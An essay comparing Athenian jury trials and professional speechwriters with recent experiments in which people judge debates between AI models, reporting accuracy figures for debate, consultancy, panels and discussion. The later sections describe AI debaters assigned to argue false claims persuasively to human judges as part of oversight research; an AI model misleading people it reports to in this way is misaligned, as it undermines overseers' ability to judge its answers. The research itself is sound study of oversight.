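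Pearson (1969), in *Demosthenes, or Pseudo-Demosthenes, xlv*, notes that Apollodorus tells his story in a few sentences and never suggests that a reasonable person could tell it differently. Modern editors have criticised the narrative with an earlier speech, *For Phormio*, in mind. Pearson objects that the new jurors had not heard that speech, so Apollodorus only had to convince men who knew what he chose to tell them. For example, Apollodorus asks why he would have refused to open the will when the jurors were going to hear it anyway. Two nineteenth-century editors, Sandys and Paley, saw a good reason to refuse, since opening it would have meant recognising it as his father's will. Pearson doubts that this is strictly true but agrees that Apollodorus did not want the jurors thinking about it.

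Apollodorus omits several awkward facts from the first trial. Phormio's friend had said that Apollodorus accepted a lodging-house under the will as the elder son, and that after Archippe's death he shared her estate with her two sons by Phormio, who could inherit only if the marriage was lawful. Apollodorus says he doesn't have enough time on the water clock to discuss the original dispute as well as the false testimony, yet about a fifth of his speech is abuse of Stephanus and Phormio.

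He could not avoid the release, so he promised to prove it false when he prosecuted the men who had testified to it. He also argued that jurors who believed in it should conclude that the will was forged, because nobody would give a release and leave the underlying documents under seal as evidence against himself. His father-in-law, Deinias, testified that he had never been present at any release. According to Phormio's friend, Deinias was one of the arbitrators whose settlement had led to the second release, on the Acropolis. The statement attributed to Deinias may be a later insertion. If it is genuine, a juror who had sat through both trials would have had good reason to suspect that somebody was lying, but jurors were chosen by lot, so it is unlikely that many men sat on both juries.

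### Did Demosthenes write both speeches?

Scholars accept that Demosthenes wrote a speech for Phormio. More than four centuries later, in his *Life of Demosthenes*, Plutarch repeated a report that Demosthenes also wrote the speeches against Phormio and Stephanus. Plutarch thought he deserved the discredit this brought him, and compared writing for both sides to selling two opponents knives from the same shop so that they could wound each other.

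The contemporary evidence that Demosthenes wrote for both sides is weaker. Aeschines, who would gladly have used such a story, accused him only of letting Apollodorus see Phormio's speech before the trial. Pearson points out that Aeschines didn't mention Demosthenes writing for both sides. Showing Apollodorus the speech would have betrayed a client, so the charge was still serious, but Aeschines was an enemy and offered no proof.

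Most scholars have relied on style to decide who wrote *Against Stephanus 1*. Several other speeches that Apollodorus delivered are so alike, and so much less polished, that one person probably wrote them, perhaps Apollodorus himself. *Against Stephanus 1* is better and closer in style to Demosthenes. G. Hüttner made the fullest case for Demosthenes in 1895, but admitted that someone might one day prove him wrong. MacDowell finds it hard to believe that Apollodorus would have hired Demosthenes, who had just helped to defeat him, and suggests that Apollodorus wrote this speech too. Konstantinos Kapparis thinks Apollodorus chose Demosthenes because he had seen how effective he was.

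Supporters of Demosthenes' authorship also need to explain why he would have agreed to write for Apollodorus. A common suggestion is that the two were political allies who both wanted to spend a festival fund on war. Pearson notes that no ancient writer gives this as the reason. The German scholar Friedrich Blass had a simpler answer, that Demosthenes wrote what Apollodorus felt and wanted to say, without much caring whether it succeeded.

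The evidence slightly favours Demosthenes as the author of the second speech, but not by enough to rely on. The comparison between the speeches doesn't depend on who wrote the second, because whoever did could use the same lease, marriage and brother to support the opposite conclusion. If it was Demosthenes, he did what an AI system does in debate training when it argues against a copy of itself.

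### What protected the jurors

The most obvious protection was that both sides could hire a speechwriter. If both did, each had someone able to find the weaknesses in the other's story. *For Phormio* shows how thorough such work could be. The speaker predicted that Apollodorus would say his mother had destroyed the papers of his father, Pasion. He then pointed out that Apollodorus had sued many of Pasion's debtors, and asked what papers he had used to do it. But the protection only worked if the jurors listened to both speeches. Apollodorus was rich and used to speaking in court, yet by his own account the jurors wouldn't listen to him.

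Hiring speechwriters worked much less well if one side was poor. If a good speech cost 100 drachmas (an invented figure), a labourer earning two drachmas a day would have spent fifty days' wages on it, while Apollodorus could have bought sixty a year with the income from the shield factory. The size of the dispute also mattered. It made sense to pay 100 drachmas to protect twenty talents, but not to recover a debt of 150 drachmas. Poor men had smaller disputes, so they would often have gone without help even if they could have borrowed the money.

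Athens gave poorer litigants some help. In a speech quoted by Bers and Lanni, Demosthenes says that Solon provided several procedures for the same offence, so that a man who could not risk the fine of 1,000 drachmas could take a private suit to an arbitrator instead. But neither this choice nor equal speaking time helped him work out what to say, and he could not remind the jurors that he had paid for warships or choruses. He could ask friends to speak for him, but he was less likely than Phormio to have friends who spoke well.

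Speechwriters also made it harder for jurors to recognise an inexperienced speaker. A poor man who had never been in court would naturally say so, but the clients of Antiphon and Lysias said the same thing in professionally written speeches. Jurors who had learned to distrust this claim might distrust it even when it was true. Rich men could also claim to be poor. Apollodorus told his jurors that his daughters would grow old unmarried because there was no money for their dowries, and said that the weak ought to be able to get justice from the wealthy. According to Phormio's friend, Apollodorus had received more than forty talents over the previous twenty years.

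Speakers also warned jurors about clever speaking. When Aeschines prosecuted Timarchus, he expected Demosthenes to speak for the defence. He told the jurors to imagine Demosthenes at home after the trial, boasting to his pupils that he had distracted the jury from the charges. He also reminded them that Athens had executed "Socrates the sophist" and asked whether they would now let Demosthenes rescue his friends. Apollodorus warned the jurors that his opponents would try to mislead them. He gave the jurors questions to put to Stephanus, such as why he had not struck out the parts of his statement that he now disowned. Phormio's friend had likewise told the jurors to ask Apollodorus how he had come by the lodging-house if there was no will.

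Some of these warnings were useful. A specific question directed attention to a gap in the other side's case, and a juror could notice whether the opponent filled it. General warnings were much less useful, because any speaker, honest or not, could give one, and they encouraged jurors to distrust an opponent without showing what was wrong with his argument. Aeschines had warned the jurors about rhetoric, but he lacked witnesses and relied heavily on Timarchus' reputation. His own rhetoric succeeded, and the jurors convicted Timarchus.

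Practice gave jurors some protection too. A man who served on fifty days a year would have heard dozens of apologies for inexperience and seen many weeping families. The old juror in Aristophanes' *Wasps* lists the performances litigants put on for him, including complaints of poverty, jokes, fables and displays of small children. He recognises these techniques, but he still enjoys them and admits that they soften his anger. Speechwriters also learned from experience, and could change a technique once it became too familiar.

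Jurors sometimes rejected an attack. At his own trial in 343, Aeschines said that Demosthenes had accused him of abusing a captive woman, and that he was relieved when the jurors refused to accept it. Harris observes that Aeschines called the accusation shameful as well as false, because it went beyond what people expected to hear in court. This is good evidence that jurors had limits, since Aeschines was describing what the same jurors had done earlier that day, though he may have improved the story before he published it. But they may have objected to the accusation because it was in bad taste, not because it was false, in which case a speechwriter could have avoided the problem by putting the same falsehood more politely.

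### What the speechwriters achieved

The speeches leave little doubt that speechwriters adapted their work to what they thought jurors believed. They hid legal research because jurors distrusted it, and they listed warships, which jurors valued. Phormio's friend told the jurors that it would disgrace them, as citizens by birth, to put money above family honour, but that men who had won citizenship through their wealth had to protect that wealth. He could then defend the marriage without asking the jurors to approve of one like it in their own families.

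It is much harder to show that speechwriters won cases that deserved to lose. Historians would need a case where they know the verdict and what really happened, and have reason to think a differently written speech would have failed. Nobody knows whether the jurors believed Apollodorus about Stephanus. Phormio won his case, but Pearson remarks that most modern readers are convinced by Phormio's version, so the verdict may have been right. Those readers, however, formed their opinion largely from the speech Demosthenes wrote to win the case. The jurors also heard the clerk read the releases, the will and the witness statements, which the surviving text of *For Phormio* leaves out, and these may have convinced them as much as the speech did.

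## Whether the juries judged well

An Athenian jury could get the facts wrong, or it could know the facts and still judge the case badly. Epicrates said that Athenogenes had described the perfume shop's debts as trifling, and jurors who believed the wrong man would have made a mistake of fact. But even jurors who knew exactly what Athenogenes had said would still have had to decide whether to release a buyer from a contract he had barely listened to. No further fact could settle that question, so an answer could only be more or less defensible. At the least, a well-informed person should be able to accept the answer after hearing both sides, and jurors should answer the same way in similar cases.

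### Why nobody can score the verdicts

To measure how often jurors got the facts right, a historian would need cases with known verdicts and independent evidence of what happened. Almost no such cases survive from Athens. Usually one speech survives, without the reply or the result. Even a complete official archive would not help much, because officials seem to have recorded only the verdict and the sentence, according to Harris's *Open Texture in Athenian Law* (2000).

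Even a high rate of correct verdicts would be weak evidence by itself that the juries judged well. If four out of five defendants were guilty, a jury that convicted everyone without listening would be right 80 per cent of the time, as often as a careful jury that misjudged one case in five.

A close vote might show which cases jurors found hard, but the figures come from speakers who were trying to persuade an audience. Lanni knows of two trials that were supposedly decided by a single vote. She cites Filonik's *Acquitted/Convicted by a Single Vote?* (2025), which collects reports of close votes and warns that they may be unreliable. One of the two is the trial of Leocrates for treason, which Aeschines mentioned about a year later while prosecuting Ctesiphon. Historians often say that Leocrates was acquitted by one vote, but an ancient dictionary, quoted in the Italian article *Ancora su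 Eschine, III 252*, cites Aeschines' passage under the heading "equal votes", which would mean a tie. Harris thinks Aeschines had a reason to exaggerate how close the vote was, but could not have lied about the acquittal so soon after the trial.

### The critics of the juries

The old juror in Aristophanes' *Wasps* gives the most damaging description of how a jury might treat the law. He boasts that if a dying father leaves his daughter and her inheritance to one man, the jurors ignore the will and give her to whoever begs best. Later his son sets up a court at home, where two dogs represent politicians and one prosecutes the other for stealing a cheese. The accused dog's puppies make the old man cry, but he still means to convict, and he acquits only because his son steers him to the wrong urn. Aristophanes mocks jurors as both too soft and too harsh. Both jokes could work as long as the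 audience recognised the faults, even if it didn't think them typical.

Plato complained that jurors could not know what they were deciding about. In his *Gorgias*, Socrates gets a teacher of rhetoric to agree that persuasion can produce either knowledge or mere belief, and that a speaker in court produces only belief. Socrates reasons that nobody could teach so large a crowd about such important matters in so short a time. Later he imagines a pastry-cook prosecuting a doctor before a jury of children. The cook reminds them of the doctor's bitter medicines and of his own sweets, and the doctor has no defence that children would accept.

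Plato recognised that a belief can be true without being knowledge. In his *Theaetetus*, Socrates says that jurors may reach the right verdict about a robbery, even though only an eyewitness could know what happened. So the argument in the *Gorgias* implies that jurors were right when a speaker happened to persuade them of the truth, but that they could not tell those occasions from the others. It doesn't prove that they were usually wrong.

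Plato also had a personal reason to distrust juries, since one had condemned Socrates in 399. The charge was that Socrates did not recognise the city's gods, introduced new ones and corrupted the young. In Plato's *Apology*, Socrates is surprised that the vote was so close, and says thirty votes cast the other way would have acquitted him. If the jury had 501 members, as historians usually assume, the vote was about 280 to 221. Socrates jokes that Meletus, one of three accusers, can claim only a third of the 280, and so would have owed the fine for winning less than a fifth of the votes if he had prosecuted alone. He also says he could have persuaded the jurors if Athens, like some other cities, had given capital trials more than a day.

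Plato doesn't report the vote on Socrates' penalty. Diogenes Laertius, a biographer writing about six centuries later, says that eighty more jurors voted for death than had voted to convict. If he is right, at least eighty men voted to execute Socrates after voting to acquit him. But Diogenes is unreliable here, because his figure for the first vote is hard to reconcile with Plato's.

Bers and Lanni call the trial of Socrates an outrage, but it is hard to tell whether even this verdict was accurate. No prosecution speech survives, and Plato and Xenophon, who wrote versions of the defence, both admired Socrates. Nobody knows how the law defined impiety, if it did. About fifty years later, Aeschines told a jury that Athens had executed Socrates for teaching Critias, a leader of the oligarchs of 404, though that was not the charge. Most modern critics object that nobody should die for such an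 offence, but that is a moral judgment, which the 280 jurors who voted to convict evidently didn't share.

The Assembly, not a jury court, made another notorious Athenian decision, so it should not count against the juries. In 406 the fleet won a battle near the Arginusae islands but failed to rescue the crews of its wrecked ships. The Assembly condemned eight of the generals in a single vote, and Athens executed the six who had come home. Socrates, who was on the presiding committee that day, objected that the procedure was illegal. The generals did not get separate trials, or the time to speak that a court would have given each of them. The Assembly kept some power to try political cases until about 355, when the courts took over the last of it.

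### Aristotle on the judgment of the many

The best-known defence of decisions by large numbers of ordinary people is in the third book of Aristotle's *Politics*. Mirhady (2006), in *Aristotle and the Law Courts*, lists six arguments and applies them to juries. The most famous is that people who are individually worse than the elite can be better collectively, because each contributes some part of goodness and wisdom. Aristotle compares this to a feast, which can be better when many people contribute than when one man provides it.

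This argument depends on some way to combine what different people know. In the Assembly, a man who understood ships could stand up and explain them, but a juror could only shout or vote. If 30 of the 401 jurors in a dispute like Phormio's had understood banking, their knowledge would have directly affected only those 30 votes.

Aristotle also argues that people can judge an expert's work without being experts, as a patient can judge a doctor's treatment. But a patient finds out whether he gets better, while jurors rarely learned whether they had been right about the facts. Frequent service therefore did not necessarily make them more accurate.

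A third argument is that a crowd is harder to corrupt than one man. Mirhady thinks Aristotle mainly meant that a crowd is less likely to be carried away by emotion. One man may lose his temper, but a whole crowd is unlikely to get angry and go wrong at the same moment. This is reasonable if each man's anger has a different cause, but a speaker in court was trying to make all the jurors angry at once about the same thing.

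Aristotle doubted that his main argument held for every crowd, and he would not have given ordinary people the highest offices. In the *Rhetoric* he wanted the laws to settle as much as possible in advance, because jurors had to decide quickly and their feelings about the litigants clouded their judgment. Mirhady notes that Aristotle also raises the possibility in the *Rhetoric* that popular courts are easier to manipulate than single judges. Mirhady finds no suggestion that the larger juries for larger claims reached fairer verdicts, and he thinks any benefit from extra jurors must have run out well before 401.

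One of the six arguments doesn't depend on the juries judging well. Aristotle warns that people who have no share in decisions become enemies of those who do, which is a reason to have popular juries even if experts would make fewer mistakes.

### Law or discretion

Modern historians disagree about whether jurors applied the law. Harris argues that they generally did. They had sworn to vote according to the laws, and litigants kept reminding them of it, in about forty passages that Harris lists as examples in an article on the oath. Many laws left their key terms undefined, but he denies that this made their meaning unimportant. The American Constitution doesn't define "high crimes and misdemeanors" either, and senators still had to consider whether President Clinton's conduct fitted the phrase. Harris accepts that any general rule leaves doubtful cases, but he claims that accusers often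 tried to stretch the law to cover them and that the courts usually refused.

He bases this on six disputes whose outcome he knows or can infer.

| Defendant | Question about the law | Who decided | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyaenus, a soldier | Does a ban on insulting magistrates at their offices cover remarks made at a bank? | Treasurers | No |
| Theomnestus | Does a ban on calling a man a "murderer" cover saying that he killed his father? | Probably an arbitrator | No |
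| Boeotus | Does using a half-brother's name count as "damage"? | An arbitrator, then probably a jury | No |
| Ctesiphon | Does a ban on crowning unaudited officials cover a crown for a private gift? | A jury | No |
| Leocrates | Is leaving the city in an emergency treason? | A jury | No |
| The father of a priestess | Does urging on an attacker count as killing? | The Areopagus | Yes |

The five refusals fit Harris's claim, but six decisions are a tiny sample, and juries made only three of them. Jurors also gave no reasons. Those who acquitted Ctesiphon may have approved of Demosthenes' career and cared little about the audit law.

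Leocrates' trial is the best evidence of the six because the two sides mostly agreed on the facts. After Macedon defeated Athens at Chaeronea in 338, he sailed to Rhodes and later settled in Megara. When he returned, the politician Lycurgus prosecuted him for treason. Lycurgus admitted that the law did not list what Leocrates had done, and asked the jurors to extend it. Harris points out that Lycurgus was one of the most powerful men in Athens, while Leocrates had no public service to boast about. The jury still acquitted Leocrates, which is a good argument that trials were not simply contests of reputation. But if the vote was close to a tie, almost half the jurors were willing to extend the law on a capital charge, so the verdict is poor evidence that jurors in general felt bound by the law's wording.

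Lanni (2004), in *Verdict Most Just*, describes the statutes as hopelessly broad and says that juries could give weight to any fact or plea a litigant raised. In *Law and Justice in the Courts of Classical Athens*, she argues that the Athenians usually preferred a verdict that suited the individual case, but that they also valued consistency and deliberately used different approaches in different types of court. Her best example of jurors' freedom is Euphiletus, who killed his wife's lover. The law plainly allowed this, yet he clearly worried that the jurors would convict him.

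Harris has replied that Lanni's view ignores key sources and that scholars have widely rejected it. Harris and Lanni are closer than this suggests. Lanni notes that earlier scholars thought Athenian courts applied the law strictly, whereas Harris leaves room for creative interpretation. They still disagree about whether jurors considered themselves bound by the law. Harris has shown that litigants argued carefully about statutes and expected this to help them. It is much harder to show that jurors who disliked the outcome the law required would still have voted for it.

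### The sale of the perfume shop

Hyperides' *Against Athenogenes* (translated by J. O. Burtt, 1954) is a useful test of both views, because the law seemed to favour the seller, Athenogenes, while the buyer, Epicrates, was the more sympathetic party. Epicrates paid 40 minae for a boy he loved, the boy's brother, their father Midas and a perfume shop. The written agreement listed small debts to two creditors and "any debt which Midas may owe to any other person". Within three months creditors had claimed about five talents (300 minae), more than seven times the price.

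Athenogenes relied on a law that made agreements binding. *The Athenian Law of Agreement* (Carawan 2006) connects it with the restored democracy soon after 403. According to Harris, the full text covered agreements that people entered into "willingly", a word Epicrates left out. Epicrates replied that only just agreements were binding. Harris suggests that he may have been relying on a law that upheld agreements unless public statutes forbade them. If so, he had to show that the sale conflicted with some other law, not just that it was unfair.

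Epicrates cited several laws. One forbade lying in the marketplace. Another let a buyer return a slave whose illness the seller had concealed, and Epicrates argued that his case was stronger because a slave falls ill by chance, whereas Athenogenes had planned the deception. A betrothal was valid only if it was honest, and a will was invalid if its author had acted under a woman's influence. Epicrates said that he had been under the influence of Athenogenes' mistress, Antigone. A law of Solon's made whoever owned a slave at the time of an offence responsible for it.

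Harris thinks this is some of the most sophisticated legal reasoning in the surviving speeches, but he also finds gaps in it. The market law did not mention contracts, and Solon's law concerned wrongdoing, not debts. Epicrates had no witness to the claim that the debts were trifling.

The speech then attacks Athenogenes' loyalty. He was a resident foreigner who had moved to the city of Troezen just before the battle of Chaeronea, although the law forbade resident foreigners to leave in wartime. He had supposedly driven out citizens while serving as an official there. Epicrates tries to make this relevant by saying that a man who broke the agreement everyone has with the city now insists on a private one.

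Hyperides' search through other laws for the lawgiver's intention supports Harris, because it would have been wasted on jurors who didn't care about statutes. But Lanni can reply that the law on agreements was so general that the jurors had to decide for themselves what counted as acceptable business. Hyperides included both the legal argument and the attack on Athenogenes' loyalty, presumably because he expected each to win some votes.

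Harris also thinks the case had legal merit, because a magistrate accepted it and Athenogenes did not enter a special plea. This is weak evidence, since Harris says in the same article that magistrates accepted almost any charge in the right form and that special pleas dealt only with procedure.

Nobody knows the verdict, but knowing it would not settle whether the jury judged well. If Epicrates lost, the jurors may have upheld the agreement or simply thought he deserved to lose for being careless. If he won, they may have accepted the comparison with the sick slave or wanted to punish a foreigner who had fled before a battle. Either result would have been defensible on the merits, because a verdict for Athenogenes would have protected people who relied on written contracts and one for Epicrates would have discouraged sellers from hiding debts. A juror who voted because of what Athenogenes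 did in Troezen would be much harder to defend.

### Overruling the Assembly

Some of the jurors' most important decisions about right and wrong came in trials like Ctesiphon's. The charge against him was a *graphe paranomon*, a public suit against someone who had made an illegal proposal. It could block a proposal before the Assembly voted or cancel a decree already passed. *Making Direct Democracy Work* (Lyttkens, Tridimas and Lindgren, 2017) dates the procedure to about 415, when it effectively replaced ostracism, a vote to exile a politician for ten years. An accuser had up to a year to prosecute a proposer, who faced a fine that could leave him in debt to the city for life. After a third conviction, he lost his political rights.

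During the fourth century the charge expanded to include proposals that were merely undesirable, so jurors often decided whether a policy was wise. They could also approve a policy by acquitting the defendant. Carawan (2019), in *How the "Crown Case" Came to Trial and Why*, explains that Aeschines acted after the Council had approved Demosthenes' crown but before the Assembly could vote on it. A prompt acquittal would have ratified the decree. The year ended without a trial and the proposal lapsed, but Demosthenes still got his crown after the acquittal six years later.

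Court review of decrees gave the Athenians time to reconsider. In 427 BC the Assembly voted to kill all the men of Mytilene, a rebel ally, and reversed the decision the next day, barely in time to stop the executions. A court reviewing a decree spent a whole day on one question and voted by secret ballot, whereas the Assembly decided several questions in a morning by a show of hands. The court's conditions were better for making a careful decision, but that doesn't show that jurors made better decisions than the Assembly.

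### Judging the courts by their effects

Nobody can check whether the verdicts were right, so some scholars have looked at how well Athens did under these courts. Josiah Ober, in *Democracy and Knowledge* (2008), argues that Athens outperformed its rivals partly because its institutions made good use of what ordinary citizens knew. Federica Carugati's *Creating a Constitution* (2019) links the legal order that followed the civil war of 404–403 to political stability and economic growth. The economists Robert Fleck and Andrew Hanssen treat the lack of legal experts as a trade-off, since expertise has drawbacks as well as benefits. Athens was also remarkably orderly although it had little means of coercion, and Lanni argues in *Law and Order in Ancient Athens* (2016) that its formal institutions helped citizens keep one another in line.

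Lyttkens and colleagues make the most specific argument. They suggest that politicians used trials over honours to find out how much support they had. Of the 35 known *graphe paranomon* cases between 403 and 322, 18 attacked a decree that honoured someone or granted citizenship. Officials in the Assembly only estimated the show of hands, but a court counted the ballots. Every jury that year came from the same 6,000 men, so one result was a guide to the next. A politician who learned that he was in the minority could avoid fights he would lose, and policy became more stable.

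The number of cases over honours may not need a special explanation, since 54 per cent of the 666 Assembly decrees whose content historians know also concerned honours. But most of those decrees survive as inscriptions, whereas the trials are known almost entirely from literature. Men who received honours wanted them carved in stone, so the inscriptions may exaggerate how common honorary decrees were.

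The claim about predictability is sound if jurors voted by political loyalty. A politician with the support of 55 per cent of the 6,000 would have won about 99 per cent of the time before a random jury of 501, and one with 52 per cent about 83 per cent of the time. But the more jurors voted this way, the worse they look as judges of argument, because most of them would have made up their minds before the speeches began.

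It also seems to conflict with Lanni's work. According to Harvard Law School's *Tracing the rule of law to classical Athens*, Lanni shows that verdicts were nearly impossible to predict, and that this weakened the courts' authority and encouraged litigation. Both claims could be true, since jurors might have had fixed opinions about Demosthenes but none about a dispute over a stranger's perfume shop.

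Evidence about the courts' effects can rule out the worst possibilities. If juries had decided commercial disputes at random, traders would have had good reason to take their business elsewhere. But disputes over sea trade had their own procedure, which depended on written contracts, so a busy harbour is weak evidence about ordinary trials. Athens also changed many institutions after 403, so it is hard to tell which of them mattered. Even a wrong verdict can help stability by ending a quarrel, if both sides accept it.

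### What gave a verdict authority

When no fact could settle a case, the loser had to accept the verdict because of who had given it. Bers and Lanni quote a litigant who told his jurors that the courts rightly had more authority than even the Council and the Assembly, because the courts' decisions were always the most just. The claim about justice was flattery, but Bers and Lanni think he exaggerated the courts' power very little.

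According to Mirhady, Aristotle regarded the court as the people acting in judicial matters. On that view, a jury that cancelled a decree was like a second meeting of the Assembly changing its mind, as it did over Mytilene. Hansen, who considers the court a separate institution, cites a law that set the death penalty for deceiving the people, the Council or a court with false promises. If the court had been the people, listing it separately would have been unnecessary.

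On either view, the jurors' authority came from the citizens, a minority of the people subject to it. Athenogenes, a resident foreigner, could not have served on a jury like the one that tried him.

Jurors also did not have to answer formally for their verdicts. Lanni contrasts them with other officials, whom the city could prosecute for their conduct in office. The old juror in *Wasps* counts this lack of accountability among the pleasures of the job. Dinarchus, a speechwriter, told one jury that the bystanders were judging it while it judged the defendant. Lanni thinks such publicity partly made up for the lack of formal accountability, even though the ballot was secret.

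When a decision turned out badly, the Athenians blamed whoever had misled them. Lyttkens and colleagues say the *graphe paranomon* rested on the belief that the people were never wrong, so a bad decree had to result from bad advice. After the executions that followed Arginusae, the Assembly regretted its decision and ordered charges against the men who had deceived it. Someone who lost in court could sue the other side's witnesses for lying, as Apollodorus did, but he could not complain that the jurors had misjudged honest evidence. This gave speakers and witnesses a reason to be careful, but it also left the city with no regular way to find out when its jurors had made a mistake of their own.

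## What experiments show about people judging AI debates

Unlike the Athenians, researchers who study AI debate can measure how often their judges are right, because they ask questions whose answers they already know. Most of their experiments also include consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an answer unopposed. If debate helps and consultancy doesn't, the benefit probably comes from having an opponent.

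### Early results with a hidden text

In the first experiments with human judges, in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave people hard reading-comprehension questions, along with one or two turns of debate between other people. These short debates did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy, according to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026).

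A year later Julian Michael and colleagues gave the debaters a text that the judge could not see. Judges then did better with debate than with consultancy when skilled people did the debating, but not when GPT-4 did. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) adds that many of the judges' errors with human consultants arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues got the same arrangement to work with AI debaters. Their human judges reached up to 88 per cent accuracy, according to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). Accuracy rose when Khan and colleagues made the debaters more persuasive.

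A debater who quotes from a hidden text gives the judge new evidence, so some of the benefit may have come from the quotations rather than from exposing bad arguments. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, suspect this because debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text too. They also think the usual comparison is unfair to consultancy, because experimenters typically tell the consultant to defend the wrong answer half the time. A consultant that could choose its own answer would be harder to beat. The judge's own answer before the debate is a more useful baseline, and two later experiments recorded it.

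### Debates about unfamiliar science

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people recruited online. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion, exoplanets and mirror-image molecules that might one day make "mirror life" possible. For each topic they wrote ten pairs of specific statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. They also asked each person a general question about the topic and arranged the groups so that about half the judges started with the right general belief and half with the wrong one.

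One topic was supersonic aircraft. A judge with the wrong general belief thinks that nobody has built an aircraft that can fly reliably at the speed of sound. The judge must choose between two statements about American policy in the 1970s. The true one is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The false one is that it funded exploratory research and then decided that such flights were not viable. The debater defending the true statement points out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976, and the other replies that a government cannot ban something that doesn't exist.

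Both debaters were copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Each had three turns of up to 100 words and did not know what the judge believed. The judge read the exchange, then answered the specific question again. In the other conditions, participants had a consultancy instead of a debate, answered a different question on the same topic after the debate, or discussed the debate with other people or with two AI models before giving a final answer.

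The main comparison is between the 92 people who read a debate and answered the same question again, and the 80 who had a consultancy. The percentages that Carro and colleagues report correspond to these numbers of people:

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 38 of 92 (41.3%) | 41 of 80 (51.3%) |
| Right afterwards | 53 of 92 (57.6%) | 39 of 80 (48.8%) |
| Wrong at first, then changed | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
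| Right at first, then changed | 4 of 38 (11%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58 and 68 | 57 and 73 |

The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but the debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. The rates at which people changed their minds are better evidence. Judges in a consultancy gave up right and wrong answers about equally often, as one would expect if they simply followed the adviser. Judges who read a debate gave up wrong answers about three times as often as right ones. This gives some support to Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

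The judges were still not very accurate. After the debate, 53 of the 92 were right, compared with about 46 if they had all tossed a coin. Accuracy rose from 20 to 44 per cent among judges who started with the wrong general belief, so most of them were still wrong. Among those who started with the right belief, it rose from 62 to 70 per cent. Neither change is statistically significant on its own once Carro and colleagues correct for the number of tests they ran.

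Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate corrected the general belief behind a mistake. Someone who had read about American policy might, for example, be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a failed test. Accuracy on such questions rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit carried over, but the result is not statistically distinguishable from guessing.

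These questions may have made debate look better than it is. The debater with the false statement also had to defend the false general belief, which in the example meant denying that anyone had built a working supersonic airliner. A lie about a matter of degree would have been easier to defend. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and did not ask specialists to check them.

The debaters had instructions but no special training. Nobody had rewarded them for persuading judges like these, so they had no chance to learn which mistakes the judges tended to make. They were more like able newcomers to the Athenian courts than like the speechwriters, who had years of verdicts to learn from.

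### Votes and discussions

Carro and colleagues also estimated how well small panels would do. They sorted 216 people who had already judged debates into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, then worked out how each group would have voted. The majority was right in 43.1 per cent of groups before they read the debate and in 62.5 per cent afterwards.

They then weighted each vote by the judge's stated confidence, so that one judge who was 90 per cent confident would outvote two who were 40 per cent confident. Accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, the best result for human judges in the study, but weighting produced the right answer in only two more groups than a simple majority. In Athens, each juror's ballot counted the same however sure he was.

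Most of the gain came from the debate, not the voting. The individuals in these groups improved by 13 points without voting. Carro and colleagues report that individual judges pooled from the same experiments were 61.3 per cent accurate after debate, so a majority of three did about one point better than a single judge, and a weighted vote about four points better. Voting also lowered the starting figure, because individuals were right a little less than half the time before the debate, and a majority of such people will usually be right less often than one of them alone.

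Judges' confidence after a debate helped predict whether they were right. Of those who were at least 75 per cent confident, 74 per cent were right. A researcher could keep only the confident verdicts, but would have to discard many debates, because only about 28 per cent of judges were at least 85 per cent confident. Confidence was a much worse guide after a consultancy, where it rose by 16 points while accuracy fell slightly.

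In another condition, groups of two to four people discussed the debate in a chat room for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator encouraging everyone to take part. Accuracy was 63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after it, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Among people who talked with two AI models, each arguing for one of the statements, accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 per cent, a change that could be due to chance. The Athenians may therefore have lost little accuracy by having jurors vote without discussion, but a few minutes of typing among strangers is a weak test of discussion, especially if nobody in the group knows the subject.

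The groups also had only three members, while the smallest Athenian jury had 201. It is not possible to predict how a panel of that size would do from the results of groups of three, because people who read the same misleading argument may make the same mistake. The judges who started with the wrong general belief were right less than half the time even after a debate, so a large panel of them would probably do worse than a small one.

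Carro and colleagues tested slightly larger panels of AI models, after instructing each model to hold a right or wrong general belief. Increasing the panel from three models to seven did not significantly improve accuracy. Requiring three copies of one model to reach a consensus reduced accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. When identical models talked without having to agree, a lone model with the right answer gave it up 25.8 per cent of the time, while a lone model with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7 per cent of the time.

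Panels did better when the seven judges were different models with different instructions about who they were. Discussion raised their accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent, and judges in the minority were more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one. Carro and colleagues changed the models and these instructions together, so they cannot tell which mattered. Debate was also less reliable with a single model as judge. Without any instructions about beliefs, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, while that of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though the fall was not statistically significant.

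### Judges with strong beliefs

Rahman and colleagues chose the COVID-19 pandemic, a subject more people feel strongly about than exoplanets. They screened 650 people and selected 68 as judges. Half accepted the scientific consensus and half were sceptical of it. The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. One was that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical masks.

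Two copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, debated over three rounds, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. Both cited sources, and the judge could question either of them between rounds. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent across 448 debates and fell slightly, from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent, across 448 consultancies.

| Judges' prior belief | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
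|---|---|---|
| Accepted the consensus | 64.2% to 71.1% | 63.4% to 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% to 69.0% | 59.3% to 64.3% |

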